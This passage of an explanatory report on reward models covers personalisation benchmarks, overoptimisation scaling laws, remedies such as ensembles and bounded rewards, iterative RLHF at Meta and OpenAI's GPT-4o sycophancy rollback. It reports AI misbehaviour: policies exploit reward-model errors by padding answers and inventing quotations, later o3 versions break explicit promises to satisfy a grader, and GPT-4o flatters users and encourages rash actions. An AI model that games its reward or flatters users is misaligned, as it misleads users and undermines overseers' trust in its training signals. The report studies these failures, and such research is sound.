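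Statements of a user's values work better. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 288 user profiles for *EVALUESTEER* by combining 18 sets of answers from the World Values Survey, an international poll, with 16 combinations of style preferences, such as warm or cold and concise or verbose. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that took opposite positions on questions such as whether family is important, then rewrote them in different styles. The reward model had to pick the answer that suited the user.

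The best model's accuracy rose from 42% with no information about the user to about 75% with a full profile, which contained around 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the relevant statements, it exceeded 99%. The study's design partly explains that last figure, because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under the same conditions. The comparison still suggests that these models could apply a stated preference but struggled to find the relevant one in a long profile. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

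Without a user profile, the reward models tended to favour secular values, although about 54% of the survey's respondents fell on the traditional side. The models also tended to favour long, confident answers. When a user's values matched one answer and their preferred style matched the other, the models tended to favour the answer in the preferred style.

### Personal reward models

Few users will write out 200 statements about themselves, so a personal reward model usually has to infer what they want from past behaviour. *Personalized RewardBench* tests this with 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that met these criteria and one that avoided them. Human checkers rated both kinds of response highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but for meeting the user's criteria they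 gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

The table gives accuracy in percent. VPL infers a hidden variable that represents the user's tastes, and PAL models each user as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences.

| Reward model | Information about the user | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | None | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | History and true criteria | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |
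| Bradley-Terry, 3 billion parameters | None | 69.0 | 71.2 | 71.0 |
| VPL, 8 billion parameters | History | 62.7 | 70.5 | 66.7 |
| PAL, 8 billion parameters | History | 52.0 | 56.7 | 57.3 |

Among the models that weren't given the true criteria, the one that performed best had no information about the user. The researchers explain that many personal criteria, such as wanting practical advice, overlap with what most people like. The rejected responses were also slightly less relevant and helpful generally, which probably made them easier to identify.

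Adding a user's past questions to the prompt lowered the accuracy of ordinary reward models. Using a separate network to first convert that history into a list of likely criteria recovered the lost accuracy and often added a little more. As in *EVALUESTEER*, the hard part was identifying which preferences mattered for the current question.

This is not a fair test of everything personal reward models can do. VPL and PAL normally learn from several choices by the same person, but the benchmark has only one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt both methods. They also trained both methods on Chatbot Arena data, which differs from the test questions.

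The benchmark also does not reliably predict which reward model will produce the best personalised policy. Across six reward models, benchmark scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with results from best-of-N selection and 0.37 with results from reinforcement learning. The model with the lowest accuracy came second with both methods.

### One shared standard or several

Outsiders can test one shared reward model for stereotypes and argue about the results, but they can't do the same for millions of personal ones, which would also depend on private data. Some answers also affect people other than the user, so personal reward models for the LMArena voters who wanted toxic requests fulfilled could favor answers that harm others.

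One argument for using several standards is that a single standard favours some values over others because of its raters, its base model and the way training combines votes. When an answer mainly concerns the person who asked, there may be no need to combine votes at all. With personal scores, the 55% of users in the opening example who prefer A would get A, and the 45% who prefer B would get B. Low-income students would get answers that mention the Pell Grant, and other users could get answers that leave it out.

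A serious objection to personalisation is that it could feed people's existing views back to them. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that training on people's preference for agreement can make a model less truthful. A personal reward model could make this worse because it would learn which views to match. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering replies more highly, so their ratings would have trained a personal reward model to reward flattery.

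The way researchers measure success can introduce the same problem. Ghate and colleagues count an answer as correct when its position matches the user's values. One survey item they use asks whether immigrants increase crime rates, which is at least partly a question of fact. To score perfectly on such an item, a reward model would have to favor whichever answer matched what each user already believed. *Personalized RewardBench* largely avoids this because its criteria describe what a user needs an answer to cover, such as how to raise a problem with a supervisor, rather than which conclusion it should reach.

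This suggests that developers could personalise style, level of detail and the needs an answer addresses, while applying one standard to factual accuracy and to harm to others. *From Constitutions to Control* describes a tool that could help enforce the shared standard. It builds the reward from rubric items based on a written constitution and fixes whether an undesirable behaviour can raise or lower the score. The policy could then never gain reward from flattery, even if raters like it.

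Contested moral questions don't clearly belong under either a shared or a personal standard. On abortion or euthanasia, a shared standard would either impose one group's answer or require the chatbot to describe several views, while a personal standard would tend to confirm what the user already thinks. Describing several views seems the safer default, but some people object to having their moral convictions treated as one option among many. A long-term trial could at least test whether personalisation entrenches people's views, by randomly assigning them to a shared or a personalised system and measuring how their beliefs and their understanding of opposing arguments change.

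## What happens when a system is trained to score highly

A held-out test measures a reward model's accuracy on the responses that policies ordinarily write. Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning then favor the responses with the highest scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so these methods produce a far larger share of overrated responses than policies ordinarily write.

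Suppose a reward model is accurate except that it adds 5 undeserved points to any response with an invented quotation, and that one response in 1,000 contains one. Only about 0.2% of held-out pairs include such a response, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. If 5 points are enough to beat every other response, best-of-16 selection returns an invented quotation 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can raise the rate further. Under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.5$, the extra 5 points multiply the best policy's odds of writing an invented quotation by $e^{5/0.5}$, or about 22,000. If all responses would score the same without those points, 96% of the policy's answers will contain an invented quotation.

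### The overoptimisation curves

Stiennon and colleagues had seen summaries get worse under strong optimisation, but measuring quality at each level of optimisation requires new human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting these ratings by using a large reward model in place of the human judge.

1. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the "gold" model.
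2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The response with the higher gold score always counted as preferred.
3. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.
4. They optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score of the results.

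The gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The number $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how soon the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

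For best-of-N selection, the KL divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, so each $N$ corresponds to a value of $d$. The table applies the first formula with the illustrative values $a=1$ and $b=0.2$.

| N | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 0.99 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 1.20 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

True quality peaks at $d=a/(2b)=2.5$, when the policy writes about 1,400 responses per prompt, and returns to its starting level at $d=5$. The curve is flat near the peak, so stopping at 150 responses gives up only 4% of the possible gain and uses about a tenth of the compute. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, roughly in proportion to $d$ once optimisation is strong, so a developer who watches only that score can't see when true quality starts to fall.

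For reinforcement learning, the formula peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, whereas the best-of-N formula returns to zero at twice its peak distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to $d=0$, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement. Reinforcement learning also needs much more KL divergence for the same gain. Best-of-N picks from responses that the policy already writes, while reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step, and some of those changes have nothing to do with the reward. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't indicate the same amount of optimization in both methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

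The researchers chose the formulas by trial and error, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they tested it up to $N=60{,}000$.

Larger proxies and more data both helped. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ was about the same for proxies of every size, while $b$ fell steadily as size increased. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, but training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

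A 6-billion-parameter policy started at a higher level and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and exploited the proxy to about the same extent. Because only two sizes were tested, this is weak evidence that larger policies are no more dangerous. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares this result with earlier work in which more capable agents often reached higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards than less capable ones.

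The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold standard was also a reward model. It had the same architecture as the proxies, so they may share errors that people would notice. The experiment also leaves out the raters' own mistakes. If people approve of a convincing wrong answer, the gold score in real training is inflated, and true quality could start to fall earlier than the curves suggest.

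### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, even though DPO trains no separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the balance between quality and KL divergence but did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse. Removing one known bias therefore doesn't remove overoptimisation, because the policy can exploit others.

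Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much any policy can gain:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 and $p$ is 1%. With 3,000 comparisons, the limit is 2.9, and any KL divergence above 4.1 is wasted. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 4.2, and the useful KL divergence rises to 8.7. A hundred times as much data raises the limit by less than half but roughly doubles the useful KL divergence.

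In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and did better than the alternatives tested. This supports the formula more than the theory behind it, because the derivation assumes that each response's quality is independent of every other's, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to new responses. The formula also gives only an upper limit, and a policy that moves too far can end up well below it.

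Reward models that reason before scoring can also be overoptimised. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that stronger reasoning doesn't necessarily make an evaluator more robust to this.

### Why the curve turns down

Random error alone would not produce the decline. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, this much true quality:

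$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every increase in score reflects a real improvement in quality, so more optimisation still produces better responses. Since true quality fell, something else must also be happening.

Gao and colleagues attribute this to the policy leaving the range of responses on which the reward model was accurate. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data. The reward model then learns that length is good, which is true up to a few hundred words. A policy can raise its score by writing 3,000 words, even though longer answers are no longer better at that length. The reward model's errors there are systematic, and the policy writes such long answers because those errors raise its score.

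*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy trained on a reward model with a low average error can still have high regret. Regret is the gap between the policy's true reward and the best achievable one, as a share of the gap between the best and the worst. Suppose a response with a true reward of 0, the lowest possible, makes up 0.1% of the test data, and the reward model gives it 1.1. Every other response gets its correct score, and the highest of these is 1. The average error is only 0.0011, but a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the worst response, so its regret is 100%.

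If the data covers every possible response, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But the permitted error shrinks with the frequency of the rarest response, and a language model has so many possible responses that the permitted error is tiny. For any fixed error above zero, some plausible data distributions allow high regret, and a KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. These are worst-case results, which assume that the errors fall in the most damaging place and that the policy is fully optimised. They show that high regret is possible despite a low test error, but not how often it happens.

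*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds that whether a KL penalty is enough depends on how often very large errors occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so. For example, if the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$, one response in a million has an error of at least 1,000. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.08. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution instead, the one-in-a-million error would be about 4.8, and the same shift would raise the average score by about 0.05.

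If errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, a policy can therefore get an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence while its true quality stays at its starting level. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty keeps improving true quality. They searched for extreme scores in open reward models and found results consistent with light tails.

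That finding seems to conflict with the declines that Gao and colleagues measured, because light-tailed, independent errors would never produce one. The independence assumption is probably the one that fails. For example, a reward model that overrates length makes its largest errors on very long answers, which are also worse.

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy slowly. Suppose a policy writes answers A and B equally often and A is better. Reinforcement learning strengthens A in proportion to the gap between the two scores. Scores of 1 and 0 therefore strengthen A 100 times as much as scores of 0.01 and 0, although both rank A above B. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. The time needed to raise true quality by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where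 $V$ is the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses, averaged over prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may score excellent answers far above terrible ones but give nearly equal scores to the middling answers that a particular policy writes. Developers therefore can't rank reward models by how well they train a policy without considering the policy itself. This problem is separate from the mismatch between base models that Malik and colleagues described. The proof assumes that training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. Some algorithms divide the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would restore the training signal in the two-answer example but would also magnify any noise in the scores.

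### Remedies

The KL penalty is the usual protection, but Gao and colleagues found it weak. For a given KL divergence, the policy's gold score was the same with or without the penalty, while its proxy score was higher with it. The penalty made training settle earlier, which had much the same effect as stopping the run early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

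Stopping early works if developers know when to stop, and for that they need a measure of quality other than the reward model's score, such as people's comparisons of saved versions of the policy. In the worked example above, stopping half a unit of $d$ before or after the peak reduces the gain by only 4%. But $b$ is unknown in practice, and a developer who assumes it is 0.1 when it is really 0.2 would aim for $d=5$ and gain nothing.

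Training several reward models can expose some errors because their scores may differ on responses unlike their training data. Suppose three reward models give a padded answer 2.0, 1.8 and 0.2, and a plain answer 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The padded answer has the higher average, but the plain answer ranks higher if each is judged by its lowest score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested such conservative rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, with a gold model as the judge. The rules nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-N selection and improved final quality by up to 70%, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

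Ensembles don't correct errors that all their members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that policies still exploited ensembles for this reason. Ensembles worked better when their reward models were pretrained separately than when the models differed only in their training on preferences, but pretraining several networks takes a lot of compute. Shared errors appear to be common. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, from three developers, were less accurate when the correct answer was hedged, so taking the lowest of their scores would probably not keep honest expressions of doubt from being scored too low.

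An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for scoring. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *WARM* by averaging the weights of several reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, which produces a single model of the usual size. In comparisons judged by a language model rather than people, a policy trained to write summaries with the averaged model beat one trained with an ordinary reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging tends to cancel what only one reward model learned, such as a mistaken label it memorised. Like an ensemble, it keeps whatever they all learned, including any errors they share.

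Another approach is to limit the reward for a very high score. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, pass the difference between a response's score and that of a reference response through the function $\sigma$ from the Bradley-Terry model. A response that scores 1 point above the reference gets a reward of 0.73, while 5 points above gives 0.993 and 10 points gives almost exactly 1. The policy therefore gains a lot by scoring somewhat above the reference and almost nothing more by pushing the score to extremes. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat test with a language model as judge, their method's win rate was at least 5 percentage points higher than those of the alternatives, and its performance held up after two full passes through the training prompts.

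Bounding the reward also helps with the invented quotations, which earned 5 extra points in that example and ended up in 96% of answers. The bounded reward turns a 1-point advantage over the reference into 0.23 and a 5-point advantage into 0.49. If the developer lowers $\beta$ to 0.115, so that a 1-point improvement has the same effect as before, the invented quotation appears in about 7% of answers. That is still nearly 70 times the starting rate, because the bound limits the size of the error but the reward still favors the invented quotation. A bounded reward can't have heavy tails, so it also rules out the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe. However, it compresses the differences between good responses, and Razin and colleagues' result implies that learning slows once most of the policy's answers are well above the reference.

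These remedies reduce different errors, so a developer can reasonably combine a bounded reward, an averaged reward model and early stopping. None of them adds information about the responses that the policy has learned to produce, which only new ratings of those responses can provide.

### Which behaviours training strengthens

The curves predict how much quality a policy will lose, but not which faults it will pick up. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics for this purpose. The push that one batch of training gives to a behaviour is

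$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\cdot\pi\cdot\bar A$$

where $\pi$ is how often the policy already shows the behaviour, $\bar A$ is its average advantage under the reward, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. An invented quotation that appears in 0.1% of responses and earns 5 extra points has a product of 0.005. Padding that appears in 30% of responses and earns 0.2 extra points has a product of 0.06, so it initially receives twelve times the push. Common, mildly overrated habits should therefore spread first, even when the reward model has much larger errors elsewhere.

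The equation's developers fitted the constant to a single run and compared the equation's predictions with the results of 318 runs. Frequency and advantage together predicted changes in behaviour more accurately than frequency alone. The equation also used measurements taken before reinforcement learning began to predict whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. This suggests that model developers could use a check that takes little compute, measuring how often the starting policy shows each known fault and how highly the reward model scores it.

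Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more formal account of how training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many tasks. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because a policy can work out what its grader rewards on any task, whereas it can use a trick learned for one kind of task only on that kind.

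An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks were diverse enough. But as a reader of the post pointed out, arithmetic also helps across many tasks, and it isn't reward-seeking. Diverse tasks should strengthen general skills of every kind, so the prediction doesn't by itself imply that reward-seeking will dominate.

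### Policies that follow their grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use "reward-seeking" only for a policy that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A policy that pads its answers because padding has earned reward may not represent a grader at all. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking policy behaves exactly as they intended.

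The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the policy believed by training two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other swapped these preferences. Stating the preferences in a prompt might not have worked, because a capable model could disbelieve them or recognise the test. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

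They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke the promise, with about 300 trials per condition.

| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
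| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the earlier version, both sets of documents also had the side effect of lowering the rate of broken promises well below the rate without them, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The evidence for reward-seeking is the difference between the two conditions, which grew almost fivefold.

A second set of tests makes it less likely that the later version had merely become more suggestible. In 14 coding evaluations, the researchers set the grader's preferences on matters such as quotation marks against those of users or developers. The tendency to follow the grader rose during training. When the documents instead described conflicting preferences between two other parties, such as users and developers, the results changed comparatively little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards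 the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards. This was a short course project on one model, whose training may differ greatly from o3's in amount and variety. Højmark and colleagues also report that the trend in o3 was stronger on some evaluations than on others.

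If reward-seeking grows with training, adding training examples may not remove it. Developers usually correct unwanted behaviour by including cases where it earns less reward. But a reward-seeking policy that correctly predicts how it will be graded earns full reward in those cases too, so training doesn't penalise it.

### From other graders to models of human ratings

The evidence on overoptimisation applies fairly directly to reward models trained on human ratings. Gao and colleagues used the prompts, model types and training methods of InstructGPT, and Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same rise and fall with human judges. The exact values of $a$ and $b$ are less likely to carry over, because human labels are noisy and raters disagree, whereas gold labels follow a single consistent standard.

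The evidence on reward-seeking is less direct. Højmark and colleagues count reward models as graders, but the documents in their main experiment described a grader for verifiable rewards. Training on verifiable rewards involves many environments, each with its own tests, so a policy can benefit from working out what the current test checks. A reward model applies one set of learned preferences to every prompt, and a policy can exploit those preferences by writing longer or more confident answers, without representing a grader. If van der Weij and colleagues are right about variety, training against a single reward model should produce less reward-seeking than training across many graders.

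The opposite is also plausible, because a unit test leaves little room for interpretation, while a policy could score higher with a learned judge of writing or advice by guessing what it rewards. Højmark and colleagues' method could measure how much a policy trained only on human preferences does this, using documents about what its reward model scores highly.

In some current systems, such as Nemotron 3.5, the same policy learns from both kinds of grader. The policy could develop a habit of working out what the grader rewards while training on coding problems. That habit could then affect how it answers requests for advice, where the grader is a model of human ratings and its errors are harder to see.

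## Keeping a reward model accurate as the system changes

A finished reward model stays the same while the policy training against it keeps changing. Suppose raters compared pairs of replies from an early policy. Often one reply answered the question and the other did not, and the reward model learned to tell such replies apart. After more training, both replies answer the question, and one is better only because it includes a correct date or a useful warning. The old ratings hardly covered such differences, so the reward model is now scoring replies unlike those that people judged.

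In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured part of this effect at Anthropic. They tested reward models only on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest this happened because good responses are harder to tell apart, two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, and the training data contained few such responses. Of these causes, new ratings can directly fix only the shortage of data.

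### Repeated rounds of rating

The usual remedy is a cycle.

1. Developers sample pairs of responses from the latest policy, and often from several saved versions of it.
2. People compare the responses.
3. Developers add the new comparisons to the old ones and retrain the reward model.
4. They test it on held-out pairs from the new batch and from earlier ones.
5. They train the next policy against it and start again.

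Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness comparisons in three stages. The table shows how accurately their final reward model predicted raters' choices at each stage.

| Source of the responses | Comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-N selection, usually from 16 responses | 52,000 | 70% |
| RLHF policies, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

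The final model had trained on data from all three stages, so the lower figures reflect harder pairs rather than out-of-date ratings. To test whether fresh ratings helped, the researchers trained one policy using 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another using 44,000 split evenly across all three. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy. The crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the later ratings may have been better as well as more recent.

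Meta ran a larger cycle for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). It collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches. Lambert counts 14 batches, which works out to about 100,000 comparisons each. Meta held out 1,000 examples from each batch for testing and trained five successive RLHF versions. Reward model accuracy rose as data accumulated and was still rising at the end. The final helpfulness model picked the response raters preferred in 80.7% of helpfulness pairs where they called one response significantly better, but in only 54.7% where they saw almost no difference. If a policy's answers become uniformly good, more pairs will be near-ties, so overall accuracy can stall even while the reward model improves.

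A new round can also undo earlier progress. Meta's third version, trained only on the best responses from the second, became worse at writing rhyming lines. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this. Meta also included responses from the previous version in each new round of ratings, so that people could compare the two versions at no extra cost.

Meta's choice of weekly batches followed an earlier failure with continuous collection at OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), people rated summaries from a policy while it was still training. Raters preferred this policy's summaries about 65% of the time over those of a policy trained on as many ratings of the original model's outputs. But the team often discovered poor labelling only after a run had finished. Some raters seem to have mainly checked whether a summary copied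 the source, a quick check that usually ensures accuracy. The policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The researchers concluded that batches were a better compromise because they leave time to check the labels.

Researchers found that ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 drifted because raters adjusted their standards as the policy changed. Comparisons avoid this problem because the rater judges both responses by the same standard.

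*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examines how much repeated rounds of RLHF help, using a gold reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most robust approach, although it limited how far the policy could be optimised. Meta restarted each Llama 2 version from the base model. Because a gold model's preferences never change, the simulation can't show how many rounds a product needs when its users and features change.

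### Fifteen versions at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, is the most detailed recent account. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and reports, in percent, how reward models trained at different dates performed on batches of ratings from late 2024.

| Last batch used in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
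|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model's accuracy fell 15 points within a month. On the December batch, the November model scored 61.9% and the December model 74.2%. Both were tested on the same pairs, so the 12.3-point gap comes from the ratings the November model lacked, not from harder questions. A developer can use this comparison to separate the two causes.

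The changing policy may not explain the whole loss. If it did, the September model should have steadily worsened, but its accuracy was about the same on the next three batches. Each batch probably had its own mix of characters, topics and raters, which a model trained on that batch could learn. Retraining did not reduce accuracy on older batches, which Nie and colleagues attribute to changing the rating guidelines as little as possible.

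Noisy test labels can hide whether retraining worked. In a separate experiment, three people rated each pair, and training raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where all three agreed. Against one randomly chosen label per pair, accuracy was between 59% and 60% with or without training.

Version 12's policy moved too far in one round. Before each release, the team calculated how often a reward model preferred the new version's responses to the old version's. For version 12, this win rate was 70.7% by the measure based on user conversations but 43.7% by the one based on internal conversations. In a seven-day trial, users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two measures as a warning and tries to keep win rates below 65%. That limit is based on one clear failure and a handful of successes, so it may not suit other developers'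 systems. A real improvement could also exceed it.

Fresh prompts also helped. A policy trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version scored 10.6% higher on depth of engagement than one trained on prompts from earlier versions. However, for all these results, raters chose the more engaging response, and the trials measured how much people used the product. Even an up-to-date reward model trained on such ratings could still favour answers that keep people talking when they would be better off stopping.

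### Errors that outlast their reward

Retraining the reward model doesn't remove what earlier policies have already learned. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for its optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to be higher for responses containing either word. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

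The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy instruction, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training, although the reward applied only with the instruction. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in the data used to train GPT-5.5 by imitation. Reusing a model's own responses this way can pass its habits on to the next model. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to suppress the habit in its coding tool with an instruction.

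OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the reward, so this may not be an error in a model of human ratings. But an error in such a model would spread the same way, and a habit of flattery would be harder to notice than mentions of goblins.

### Thumbs up, thumbs down and the GPT-4o release

Products can also collect fresh judgements from users, at almost no cost, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict these reactions, but decided that the predictions were unsafe as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users often didn't react to a useful clarifying question but gave the final answer a thumbs up, so the models gave long answers higher scores than questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common. The models could even predict reactions well by identifying the type of conversation,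 since some types attract more positive reactions than others. The team used the predictions only as an additional score when choosing responses for imitation training.

OpenAI used users' thumbs up and thumbs down as an additional reward in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model too flattering. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said that the new reward was one of several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

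This can happen without any reward model becoming less accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 1.5 points above the honest one. With a weight of 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.2 on the thumbs reward, the honest reply scores higher overall by $0.8\times1-0.2\times1.5=0.5$. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.25. The order reverses once the thumbs reward has more than 40% of the weight.

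Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was a known risk, but no one explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and no release test measured it. OpenAI chose the positive results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

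Press reports add detail about that choice. In Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, employees describe a version called HH that users preferred and were more likely to return to daily. The team that handled ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate the user and prolong the conversation. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. If so, the user trial was biased towards flattering versions, because flattery makes people more likely to return.

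The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that this behaviour was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A direct test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem. The company could have given the old and new versions the same 1,000 prompts in which a user was mistaken or planned something rash, and counted how often each version endorsed the mistake or plan. A rise from 20% to 30%, for example, would have been about five times the sampling error. A larger user trial would not have helped, because it would only have measured the same approval more precisely. Testing the thumbs reward on held-out reactions would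 not have helped either, because the reward might have predicted those reactions very well.

Such a test finds only faults that someone has thought to measure. Among the existing checks, only the expert testers noticed the problem without a test designed for it, but they had no power to stop the release.

OpenAI responded by making faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality grounds to block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and publish known limitations with each update.

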